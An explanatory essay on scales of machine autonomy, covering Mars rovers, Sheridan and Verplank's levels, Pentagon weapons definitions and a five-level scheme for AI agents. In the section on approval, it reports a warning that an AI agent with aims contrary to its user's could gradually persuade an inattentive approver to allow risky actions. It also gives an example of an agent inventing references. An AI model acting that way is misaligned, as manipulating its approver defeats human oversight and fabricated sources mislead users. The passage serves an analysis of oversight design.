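# Levels of machine autonomy: human involvement, system complexity, and the limits of discrete scales

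## What people mean by an autonomous machine

To engineers, a machine's autonomy is its ability to perform a stated task without human input. Car makers, armed forces, regulators and AI developers often sort machines by autonomy, usually into a few numbered levels. Some of these scales rank machines by how little a person has to do while the machine runs. Others rank them by how complex the machine is, or by how hard its task and surroundings are, and often produce a different order.

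A thermostat and a Mars rover illustrate the disagreement over what makes a machine autonomous. Once someone has set the temperature, a thermostat can switch the heating on and off for months without supervision. The rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which NASA landed on Mars in January 2004, typically received a new list of commands from Earth every Martian day. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007), written by engineers who worked on the rovers, reports that those commands could specify how far to turn each wheel. The thermostat needs far less human involvement, but few people would call it the more autonomous of the two, even when engineers were directing the rover step by step. The rover could map the ground from pairs of camera images and steer around rocks that no one on Earth had seen.

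The definition above comes from the military analyst Paul Scharre. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) argues that calling a machine autonomous means nothing until one has named the task. A thermostat is autonomous at holding a room at a set temperature. A rover that follows a path sent from Earth is not autonomous at choosing its path, though it may be autonomous at another task. Spirit, for example, checked readings such as its tilt and motor currents eight times a second, and could stop if one passed a limit. The definition does not rank the thermostat against the rover, because they do different jobs, so the impression that the rover is more autonomous must come from something else.

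### Three meanings of one word

Scharre thinks people misunderstand each other because they use "autonomy" for three different things. The first is the relationship of control between human and machine. The machine may wait for a person's approval (human in the loop), run while a person watches and can intervene (on the loop), or run with no possibility of intervention (out of the loop). The second is the machine's complexity, which can range from a simple switch to a program that learns. Some writers divide this range into "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous". The third is the type of decision the machine makes in place of a person.

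His example is a mine and a toaster. Both work by a very simple mechanical switch, and neither needs a person once someone has armed the mine or pressed down the toaster's lever. They have the same control relationship and complexity, but differ in the decision being automated, and so in how much harm they can do.

Scharre claims that all three dimensions are independent. The mine and toaster establish only part of that, since they differ on only one dimension, but pairs that differ on the others are easy to find. An old mechanical thermostat and a "learning" one do the same job unattended but differ greatly in complexity. Spirit could reach the same rock by following an exact path sent from Earth or by finding its own way to a set of coordinates, which changes the control relationship but not the machine or the task. Independence here means that knowing a machine's place on one dimension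 does not settle its place on the others. It does not mean that every combination exists, and nobody has built a car that can drive itself across a city using a mechanism as simple as a toaster's.

Of the three, Scharre gives the most weight to the decision. In *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk he gave to diplomats for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, he notes that armed forces have for over 70 years used missiles and torpedoes that nobody can control after launch. A person still picks the target, whereas an autonomous weapon, in Scharre's sense, would pick its own. It need not be any more intelligent than the missile. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) divides a single attack into tasks that include tracking and identifying targets, aiming, selecting one to engage,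 timing the shot and homing in. A machine might do any of these while people do the rest. Similarly, a car might drive itself to a destination its passenger chose.

Some writers use the word "autonomous" more strictly. For philosophers, an autonomous being governs itself. In *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, Wheeler separates that demanding sense from a milder one that covers any system to which people hand over significant control. To show how a machine could have autonomy in degrees, he borrows three questions from the philosopher Margaret Boden: how far the machine's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arise within the machine rather than from an outside designer, and how far the machine can reflect on them and change them. An ordinary thermostat scores zero on all three. Boden's questions concern what goes on inside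 a machine, so they are closer to Scharre's complexity than to his control relationship, and they too form three separate scales.

In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook attributes much of the argument over whether autonomous weapons are lawful or wise to an often unstated disagreement about what "autonomous" means.

### What a machine can do and what people let it do

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two everyday senses of autonomy. The first is self-sufficiency, the capability to carry out a task unaided, as when a person can live without help. The second is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as when a region has its own government. A machine can have one without the other, since it may be free to act but do the job badly, or be able to do the job but never get permission.

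Self-directedness is close to Scharre's control relationship, but self-sufficiency differs from his complexity. A thermostat is about as simple as a machine can be, yet Bradshaw and colleagues credit it with an admirable degree of both self-directedness and self-sufficiency within its one small task, as long as it stays calibrated. They add that its makers did not intend it as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Self-sufficiency depends on the task and setting as well as the machine, so the same device can have it in one setting and lack it in another.

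Bradshaw and colleagues plot a machine's capability against its freedom and identify a problem at each corner of the graph. A machine with little of either is a burden on its operators, who have to do most of the work. They call it over-trust when a machine has much freedom but little capability. The thermostat left alone in Antarctica would be a harmless example. Under-reliance is the reverse, when a capable machine is given little freedom. They advise designers to increase capability and freedom together, but even a machine with plenty of both can cause trouble if the people around it cannot tell what it is doing or why.

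Their example of under-reliance is the early Mars rovers. They write that NASA, fearing the cost of a failure, had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage machines that could have done more alone. The engineers' own accounts partly support this. Sojourner, which reached Mars in 1997, was the first spacecraft able to do some of its own driving. Biesiadecki and colleagues repeat an earlier report that its operators greatly underused that ability, partly out of general caution.

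Caution was less of a reason for human control of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Their computers ran at 20 megahertz and often needed two or three minutes to process one pair of images. A rover could cover up to 124 metres an hour on a path planned on Earth, but only 10 to 36 when it looked for obstacles itself, and 6 when it also used its cameras to measure how far it had moved. Energy and temperature typically limited driving to one and a half to two hours a day. Engineers therefore planned the first stretch by hand, as far as they could see safe ground in the images, and let the rover find its own way after that. Driving 70 metres this way took about an hour and a half, compared with two to seven hours if the rover had looked for obstacles the whole way.

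It is hard to call that under-reliance, because the rovers could choose a safe path, but too slowly to be worthwhile on open ground. Directed driving also took time, and in the first months people on Earth spent up to ten hours preparing a drive of 20 to 40 metres. When Spirit had to go over a rise into ground that no camera had yet imaged, it could continue only in autonomous mode. The rovers' self-sufficiency depended on how many hours of power they had left as well as on their software.

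Later hardware let rovers do more of their own driving. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has a second processor and a chip that speeds up its image processing. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover has done over 90 percent of its driving autonomously. For its predecessor Curiosity, the share is about 6 percent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). The number depends on what one counts. Maimone and colleagues report that Perseverance covered 75 percent of the distance in its standard autonomous mode, steering around obstacles by itself, and 23 percent in a mode that simply follows a path from Earth.

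People also still do much of the work. Drivers on Earth study the images and set the waypoints that Perseverance drives between. Semafor's *NASA trials AI-powered driving of Mars rover* (2026) reports that NASA tried giving that job to an AI system for two days. Engineers no longer have to direct every step, as they did with early rovers, but no Mars rover yet works without them.

### Sorting, ranking and machines that cannot be ranked

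A taxonomy sorts things into classes but doesn't have to rank them. A supermarket, for example, shelves fruit, bread and cheese separately without ranking one above another. Machines could be classified in the same way, but levels of autonomy also rank the classes from less to more autonomous.

Psychologists call a set of ordered classes an ordinal scale. It is one of four kinds of scale that Stevens (1946) distinguished in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, and it gives an order without distances. The questionnaire answers "rarely", "sometimes" and "often" form such a scale. "Often" is more than "sometimes", but nobody can say by how much, or whether the step is as big as the one from "rarely" to "sometimes". *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes Stevens's warning that averages are "of questionable propriety" when only the rank order is known.

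Averaging a machine's levels across its functions can mislead, because the numerals only mark order. Relabelling the levels can change which machine scores higher, even if the machines stay the same. Suppose one machine performs two functions at levels 1 and 5, and another performs both at level 3. Each averages 3. If the five levels are instead labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, the first machine averages 5 and the second still averages 3. With the labels 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, the first averages 3.5 and the second averages 4.

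An ordinal scale ranks any two things in different classes, but a partial order may leave some pairs unranked. *Order theory* gives the example of a workplace where an IT manager and a marketing manager both report to the chief executive, who ranks above them. Neither manager reports to the other, so the reporting lines don't rank one above the other or make them equals.

When machines are judged on several dimensions, the natural rule is that one is more autonomous than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This rule gives only a partial order, which means it can leave two machines unranked. If the thermostat scores 3 for independence from people and 1 for complexity, and the early rover scores 1 and 3, the rule does not rank them because each scores higher on one dimension.

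Weighting the scores and adding them up gives a single ranking, but whoever chooses the weight decides the result. If independence gets the weight *w* and complexity gets 1 − *w*, the thermostat's total is 1 + 2*w* and the rover's is 3 − 2*w*, so the thermostat ranks higher whenever *w* is above one half. Adding ordinal scores is also open to the same objection as averaging them.

### Why levels are popular, and three ways they can fail

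People want levels anyway, for ordinary reasons. A buyer wants to know what a machine will do without staff, and an insurer wants to know who or what was in charge when it crashed. Regulators need categories they can attach duties to. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* notes that dividing autonomy into categories lets defence planners, lawmakers and human rights groups treat different weapons differently. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, finds that the research literature also uses levels to describe what a system can do without human direction and to compare systems. Levels are also easy to explain, which may matter as much as the other reasons.

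Critics tend to treat three different mistakes about levels of autonomy as one, though each needs a different fix. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, listed several common misreadings of an early scale, in a passage that Bradshaw and colleagues reprint. One sentence of the list includes the beliefs that levels are discrete, that they form steps of increasing difficulty, and that a vehicle operates at only one level.

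A scale may be too coarse. The Perseverance rover has one driving mode in which it stops at an obstacle and another in which it goes around. A scale with a single class for "drives itself under supervision" would put both modes in that class. Adding a level would separate them.

When a scale combines several dimensions into one order, the solution is to report the dimensions separately and accept that some machines cannot be ranked against others. Adding levels does not help, because even a scale with a hundred levels would have to place the thermostat above the rover, below it or at the same level.

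Even a fine scale that measured only one thing, such as human involvement, could mislead if people assigned a single level to a whole system for all of its operation. On one drive up steep ground in 2005, operators commanded the rover Spirit to follow a path fixed on Earth for 1.5 metres, then to move another half a metre only if it judged the way safe. It then drove 19 metres while tracking its own position among obstacles that people had marked, and 10.5 metres while looking for hazards itself. A level chosen to fit the 19-metre stretch would have been wrong for the other 12.5 metres, about 40 percent of the drive. In this case, the level should apply to one function over one stretch of time instead of to the rover.

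## Levels set by what the human does

Human-involvement scales, which include the driving levels that car makers use, rank machines by how much they leave for people to do. One of the earliest, and still among the most quoted, comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people control undersea vehicles remotely, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine that lets a person see and handle things in a place too deep or dangerous to visit.

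By the 1970s computers had become small and cheap enough to take over part of this work. A person and a computer could share control by working on a task together, or trade control, with the computer working alone until the person took over again. In one experimental system at MIT, an operator taught a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt by moving the arm to each position and pressing a button to record it. The stored program gave the nut half a turn, pulled on it, and measured the resistance, repeating these steps until the nut came free. The operator could start the program with one button and interrupt it by pulling on the control stick.

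Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, reworded the levels for automation in general while proposing that each of four stages of a task have its own level. The table paraphrases both versions.

| Level | 1978 version | 2000 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
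| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not do | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
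| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the human a limited time to veto the action |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did | The computer acts, then always tells the human |
| 8 | The computer tells the human only if asked | The computer tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | The computer tells the human only if it decides to | The computer tells the human only if it decides to |
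| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human | The computer decides everything and ignores the human |

Some of the changes in wording would move a machine to another level. The nut-removal program fits level 1 in the 1978 version, because the operator worked out every step and the computer only carried them out. It fits no level well in the 2000 version, where the computer does nothing at level 1 and proposes or chooses actions at the higher levels. A navigation program that lists every route and recommends one is at level 3 in the 1978 version. In the 2000 version, it could be at level 2 because it lists the routes or level 4 because it recommends one.

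The change at level 6 matters most for safety. A machine can allow two seconds for a veto and meet the 2000 wording, but two seconds is rarely the "plenty of time" that the earlier wording required. Reports that a system operates at level 6 should therefore name the version and preferably give the veto time in seconds.

The steps of the scale also differ in kind. Up to level 4 the computer only advises. At level 5 it acts with the human's permission, and at level 6 it can act without it. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the human learns afterwards. None of the ten levels depends on how difficult the job is.

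### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on weapons often reduce these distinctions to Scharre's three relationships, in which a human is in, on or out of the loop. The loop is the repeated cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the human is in the loop at level 5, where the machine acts only if the human approves, and on the loop at level 6, where it acts unless the human stops it.

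Levels 8 to 10 usually leave the human out of the loop, but whether level 7 does depends on timing. Suppose a machine takes a series of actions and reports each one as soon as it is done. A person who gets the first report may be able to stop the second action if it comes a minute later, but not if it comes a hundredth of a second later. The same machine could therefore have a human on the loop when its actions are far apart and out of the loop when they are close together.

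Officials do not always use the phrases this way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine uses "human in the loop" for systems "in which a human initiates actions", and describes an expected move towards systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. If software proposes a strike and an officer approves it, the officer is in the loop in Scharre's sense but did not initiate the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but that statement does not specify which decisions are critical or which sense of the phrase the official meant.

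### How the Pentagon defines autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, categorizes weapons mainly by who selects the target, rather than by whether a human is "in the loop." CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary that predates the current directive, says the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in department policy.

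The department calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Some of these weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target.

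Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a commentary from July 2026, matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. But the Pentagon counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if an operator picked the target, even when nobody can call them back. During a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing radio contact. Such a drone could be semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's test even though no human was in or on the loop for the last part of its flight.

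The department's examples of a specific group include a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too general to qualify. Just Security describes a case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, the definition leaves unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected or are choosing targets themselves.

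One weapon could also meet both main definitions, because a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to attack only what an operator has selected. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission, and the company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator must decide whether to attack each target. Bradshaw and colleagues would say that the drones have more self-sufficiency than self-directedness.

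A weapon's category affects whether senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before it enters service. Most autonomous weapons need this approval. A weapon that the department intends to use only semi-autonomously does not, even if its hardware could operate with more autonomy. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The directive does not cover mines, though an armed mine needs no further human input.

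The wording has changed little since the department issued the first version in November 2012. The original definition, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted it at the time, referred to intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change matters little.

A larger change may be coming. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which the president signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War until 3 September (90 days) to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) No new version seems to have become public by early October 2026, though there may be an unpublished one, so the 2023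 definitions appear to remain in force.

The memorandum does not prescribe new definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. The current directive covers only weapon systems, so it may not apply to a program that recommends targets to the people who fire weapons. If it doesn't, even a perfect definition of an autonomous drone would not cover much of the automation used in an attack.

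### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Human-involvement scales now also cover AI agents that do office work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as software that contains one or more AI models and acts in an environment, such as a computer with a browser and files. It defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

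Their definition differs from Scharre's because the user is whoever makes the first request, and that user can be another agent. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, so the chatbot is the medical agent's user. An agent could therefore rank low on this scale by consulting its user at every step, even if no person takes part.

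They take one imaginary research assistant through all five levels to show that the level can change while the agent's abilities stay the same. Its model can operate a computer by looking at the screen, about as well as the one OpenAI released for that purpose. Its tools let it click through programs, browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares an ordinary computer with its user. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

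At level 1 the user is the operator and does the planning. When the user opens a search engine, the agent suggests search terms. It summarises reports on request and looks up concepts the user highlights. Once the user starts analysing data, it suggests code completions. It may offer other help, but does not act on its suggestions without approval. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes expert work and people trying to learn a skill.

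At level 2, the user is a collaborator who divides the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. In the example, the user leaves the reading and summarising to the agent but keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. Both work at the same time and may add their findings to a shared document. When the agent reports that an article is behind a paywall, the user decides to skip it. The user can take over any of the agent's work, for instance if the user notices that the agent has started inventing references.

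At level 3, the agent takes the lead and the user is a consultant. The agent asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with them. A user who wants to see the research questions before data analysis begins has to ask, and the agent then rewrites the plan. The user can pause the agent, comment on its document and have it redo earlier steps, but may have no way to take over the work or edit the results freely.

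At level 4, the user only approves. Before the work starts, the user can list actions that require permission, such as getting past a login screen. The agent displays its plan but does not ask for comments. It asks the user for a password or an access key for an analysis tool when it needs one, and finds another method if the user has no key. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm. A level 3 agent might instead ask what kind of report the user wants.

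At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent plans the research, reads, downloads data, writes code, draws the charts and finishes the report, changing its approach whenever something blocks it. The user can read a log of the agent's actions, but the only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything down. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can build up over many steps. They see a better case for level 5 when the agent works in a closed environment, or when the material is so complex that a person's help would make the result worse.

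At higher levels, the agent asks the user for less and the user has less control over it, but one can change without the other. A developer could build an agent that never asks for anything but lets its user take over at any moment, and it would not fit neatly into any of the five levels. The emergency switch also complicates comparisons with other schemes. Feng and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous when an observer can watch and stop it, but that observer is on the loop in the military sense, and the Pentagon would call a weapon with that arrangement operator-supervised.

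### Autonomy as a design decision

The research assistant example supports the paper's main claim, that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from an agent's capability and environment. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same, yet the agent can operate at any of the five levels. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a much weaker one can work alone on a simple, well-defined task.

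Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, to include whatever prompts software to act. In their example, an agent that can use a calculator but cannot browse the web has little agency because it can do little. It may still have a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day and works through large numbers of calculations unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but stops regularly for its user's feedback has more agency and less autonomy than the calculator agent.

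They regard agency and autonomy as two things a developer can adjust separately. A developer worried about what an agent might do can reduce its agency by taking away some of its tools, or reduce its autonomy by requiring approval before it uses them.

Developers can lower the autonomy level of almost any agent by making it stop and ask the user. They can also make an agent run unattended by removing questions it needs answered, but it will fail more often. By Feng and colleagues' definition, that agent still has high autonomy, because they define autonomy by what developers designed the agent to do without the user, whether or not it succeeds. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, this definition covers self-directedness but not self-sufficiency.

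### Finding an agent's level by testing it

If developers choose the level, others need a way to check it. Benchmarks mostly measure how many tasks an agent completes alone, and inspecting its code does not show how it interacts with a user. Feng and colleagues therefore sketch an "assisted evaluation", in which a user, who can be a person or another AI agent, stands by to help.

The testers choose a set of tasks and a success threshold. In the first round the agent works without help, and if it reaches the threshold on all the main tasks, the testers class it as level 5. Otherwise they run the tasks again with a user in the level 4 role, who does things such as approving and rejecting actions. If the agent still falls short, the user acts as a consultant in the next round, and so on down the scale until the agent succeeds. The user records every kind of help they give, and the testers work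 out the level from that record. Since reaching level 1 would take five rounds, testers can save effort by starting at the level they expect and then trying more or less help.

The procedure looks for the least help an agent needs to succeed, which depends on how good the agent is. Suppose a developer replaces an agent's model with a better one and changes nothing else. The success rates below are invented and, for simplicity, don't vary by task.

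| Model | No help | Approvals | Consultation | Collaboration | User in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 55% | 65% | 82% | 91% | 95% |
| Newer | 84% | 86% | 89% | 93% | 96% |

With a threshold of 80 percent, the agent is at level 3 with the older model and level 5 with the newer one, although its developer made no new decision about the user's role. With a threshold of 90 percent, it is at level 2 with both models. Harder tasks would also lower its level. These changes are hard to reconcile with a definition of autonomy as a design decision separate from capability.

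An agent's design sometimes affects the outcome. If developers build an agent to wait for approval before important actions, it will stall in the unassisted round however capable it is. The evaluation then measures whichever is lower, the limit set by the agent's design or the limit set by its ability.

The test result could be misleading for a weak agent with no built-in limits. The older version above may have nothing in its design that makes it consult anyone, but the testers would still class it as level 3 because it needed a consultant to succeed. Someone who trusted that label might expect the agent to stop and ask, when in ordinary use it would carry on alone and fail 45 percent of the time. That would be over-trust in Bradshaw and colleagues' sense, and the test result would not show it. Feng and colleagues might avoid this by counting only help that the agent requests, as one of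 their descriptions of the test suggests, but an agent that never asks could then fail every round and receive no level.

Their best reply is that they accept that capability and environment clearly affect autonomy, and claim only that a developer can vary the design while both stay fixed. The test can then still compare two designs if both use the same model, tasks and threshold. They also base the level on the record of how the user helped, which contains more than a score. Their proposal for autonomy certificates follows the same reasoning, since a developer would have to renew a certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment.

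That reply preserves the comparison between designs, but a single test result still depends on both design and ability. A clearer report would state separately what the developer allows the agent to do alone and how often it succeeds.

### Approval without checking

A user who reads every request and one who clicks "approve" without looking are both approvers, so their agents are both at level 4, although the second agent is close to level 5 in practice. Feng and colleagues use a similar example to criticise AI companies' safety frameworks, some of which treat an agent's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. A level 5 agent might meet that criterion while a level 4 agent does not. They argue that the two pose similar risks if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to start earning.

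They leave open how to keep level 4 users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping", and warn that an agent with aims contrary to its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The best defence of their scale is that it describes the role a developer offers, which the developer can improve, for example by asking for fewer approvals and explaining each one better. That defence is reasonable if the scale is a design tool, but it helps less if an insurer or regulator wants to infer from level 4 that somebody is checking.

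Assisted evaluation would not necessarily distinguish a careless user from a careful one. A record with no rejections could come from either if the careful user's agent never proposed anything bad. To tell them apart, testers would have to insert some bad proposals and count how many the user rejects.

The same difficulty affects weapons. A weapon is semi-autonomous, and its operator is in the loop, even if the operator confirms each target after a one-second glance. The Department of Defense requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which concerns the quality of the decision as well as who makes it. But Just Security points out that the phrase has no agreed definition, and in 2016 US diplomats described it as deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment varies with the setting.

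### Simple and powerful machines at the same level

The calculator agent is at level 5 if its user can only watch it and switch it off. The version of the research assistant that browses the web, runs its own code and writes a full report is also at level 5. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon could likewise put very different systems in one category. Just Security notes that the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and which reportedly uses AI to recognise and choose its targets, would be in the same category.

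Feng and colleagues can answer that the calculator agent and the research assistant differ in agency, which their levels deliberately leave out. A high level means only that the user is not involved, and anyone who wants to know what an agent might do should also look at its tools. This is a good answer, but it means a level cannot indicate risk without a second measure, and Feng and colleagues do not divide agency into levels. Counting an agent's tools would not be enough, since an agent whose only tool transfers money can do more damage than one with a dozen calculator tools.

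## Levels set by the complexity of the machine, the task and the surroundings

Most people would call the research assistant more autonomous than the calculator agent, although neither needs help from its user. The research assistant does a harder job in less predictable surroundings. Complexity scales build on that intuition by ranking a machine on the difficulty of the tasks it does alone, the complexity of the surroundings it can handle, or the complexity of its own inner workings.

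A machine, its task and its surroundings are not always equally complex. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a very hard task in very simple surroundings, since both players can see the whole chessboard and it changes only when one of them moves. An early robot vacuum cleaner was a simple machine with an easy task, but it worked in rooms where people, pets and chairs moved about. A large language model adding two and two is a very complex machine with a trivial task, and its surroundings are one line of text.

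Surroundings are hard to score separately from the machine. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, gives two reasons why surroundings can be complex. First, they keep changing regardless of what the machine does, so it has to keep observing them. Second, the complexity comes partly from the machine's own limits, since its sensors may miss things, its computer may be too slow and its motors may be imprecise. The same field of rocks would be harder for Spirit than for Perseverance, because Perseverance processes images much faster.

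### Automatic, automated and autonomous

The best-known ranking of machines by their own complexity has three classes. In Scharre's version, an automatic machine gives a simple, fixed response to a trigger, like a mechanical thermostat. An automated machine follows a longer set of rules, like a programmable thermostat with a weekly schedule. An autonomous machine directs itself towards a goal in ways that people could not easily predict by reading its code. Writers broadly agree on this order but not on where each class begins.

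Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, a US think tank on air power, distinguishes autonomous machines from automated ones by their ability to sense new conditions and adapt to them. Her example of automation, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine, is a washing machine that works through a programmed series of tasks but cannot sense an unbalanced load, stop and rebalance itself. Many washing machines now do detect an unbalanced load and turn the drum slowly to spread the laundry out, but they do this by following a fixed program. Because the institute also equates automation with deterministic programming, these machines are automated by that test but at least slightly autonomous by the test of adaptation.

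The Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing on unmanned aircraft, defines autonomy as the ability to "independently self-direct in an adaptive manner" and adds that this implies some machine learning. That would exclude Spirit, which navigated by rules that engineers had written. Molina criticises calling a system intelligent because it contains a neural network, since this credits the system for using a tool instead of for solving problems. The same objection applies to defining autonomy by the use of machine learning.

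Predictability is no easier to use as a boundary, because it depends on who is predicting. An engineer who wrote a drone's software may know exactly why it turned left, while the soldier operating it has no idea. The drone would then be automated to the engineer and autonomous to the soldier.

Other definitions leave out the ranking. A 2015 briefing by the Autonomy COI, a group concerned with Pentagon research on autonomy, repeats the Defense Science Board's 2012 definition of autonomy as a capability that makes an action automatic or, within set limits, self-governing. This definition makes automatic action a form of autonomy rather than a level below it. Yet Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* (2014) quotes a defence report that criticizes the use of "autonomy" for merely automated operations.

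Blackburn (2002), in *Autonomy and Intelligence*, objects to calling every mechanism that works by itself autonomous. He argues that governing oneself must involve more than perpetual motion, and asks whether the earth's path around the sun is autonomous. Scharre's definition excludes the earth more simply, because nobody has given it a task. The definition does not exclude the thermostat, so anyone who wants to do so needs a further test of complexity.

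Durst, Gray and Trentini (2013), in *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level*, propose a finer measure of the machine itself. They combine tests of an unmanned vehicle's components into a single number that ranges from fully non-autonomous to fully autonomous. The measure is "non-contextual" because it excludes the mission and the setting, both of which are scored in the US framework ALFUS. A buyer could use it to compare vehicles before deciding where to send them.

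The drawback is that a vehicle keeps the same level even in places where it is useless. *Autonomy levels*, a robotics web page by RoboticLab, explains that the model separates autonomy from performance. A vehicle that attempts its mission unaided and fails therefore keeps its level. By Scharre's definition, that vehicle is not autonomous at the mission, because it cannot perform it.

### Clough's levels for unmanned aircraft

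Penney points out that the Pentagon usually classifies unmanned aircraft by their size and weight or by how high they fly, not by what they can do alone. To fill that gap, Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory published a scale of "autonomous control levels" in a 2002 paper, *Metrics, Schmetrics!* The table paraphrases the scale.

| Level | Name | What the aircraft can do |
|---|---|---|
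| 0 | Remotely piloted vehicle | Follow a remote pilot's commands |
| 1 | Execute preplanned mission | Fly a mission loaded before take-off |
| 2 | Changeable mission | Check its own condition and switch to another stored or uploaded plan |
| 3 | Robust response to faults and events | Compensate for most failures, and turn back if it can no longer do the job |
| 4 | Fault- and event-adaptive vehicle | Replan its own route when something unexpected happens |
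| 5 | Multi-vehicle coordination | Avoid other aircraft and carry out a plan that people gave to a group |
| 6 | Multi-vehicle cooperation | Work out with other aircraft how to reach the group's goals |
| 7 | Battlespace knowledge | Track opponents over a limited area and predict their movements |
| 8 | Battlespace cognizance | Infer opponents' tactics and plan with the group to meet broader goals |
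| 9 | Battlespace swarm cognizance | Infer opponents' strategy and share out the planning within a swarm |
| 10 | Fully autonomous | Do the whole job with little guidance |

In a passage quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Clough's team said it looked for measures in research on human performance because the laboratory was designing algorithms "to replace pilot decision functions". The team chose the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military model of how a person makes decisions in combat. The scale sets out what an aircraft must be able to do at each of these four stages.

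A measure of operator involvement alone would show that a pilot had handed over decisions, but not how hard those decisions were. One aircraft might follow a stored route, while another detects engine damage and plans a new route to a nearer runway. If neither requests operator input, both get the same level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but Clough puts the first at level 1 and the second at about level 4.

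Up to level 4 the order is easy to defend, because each level lets the aircraft deal with more kinds of surprise. From level 5 the aircraft must also deal with other aircraft, and from about level 7 with opponents. These are different skills, and an aircraft can have one without another. A small drone that flies in close formation but cannot detect a failing motor has no obvious level, and neither does an aircraft that handles every emergency well but always flies alone.

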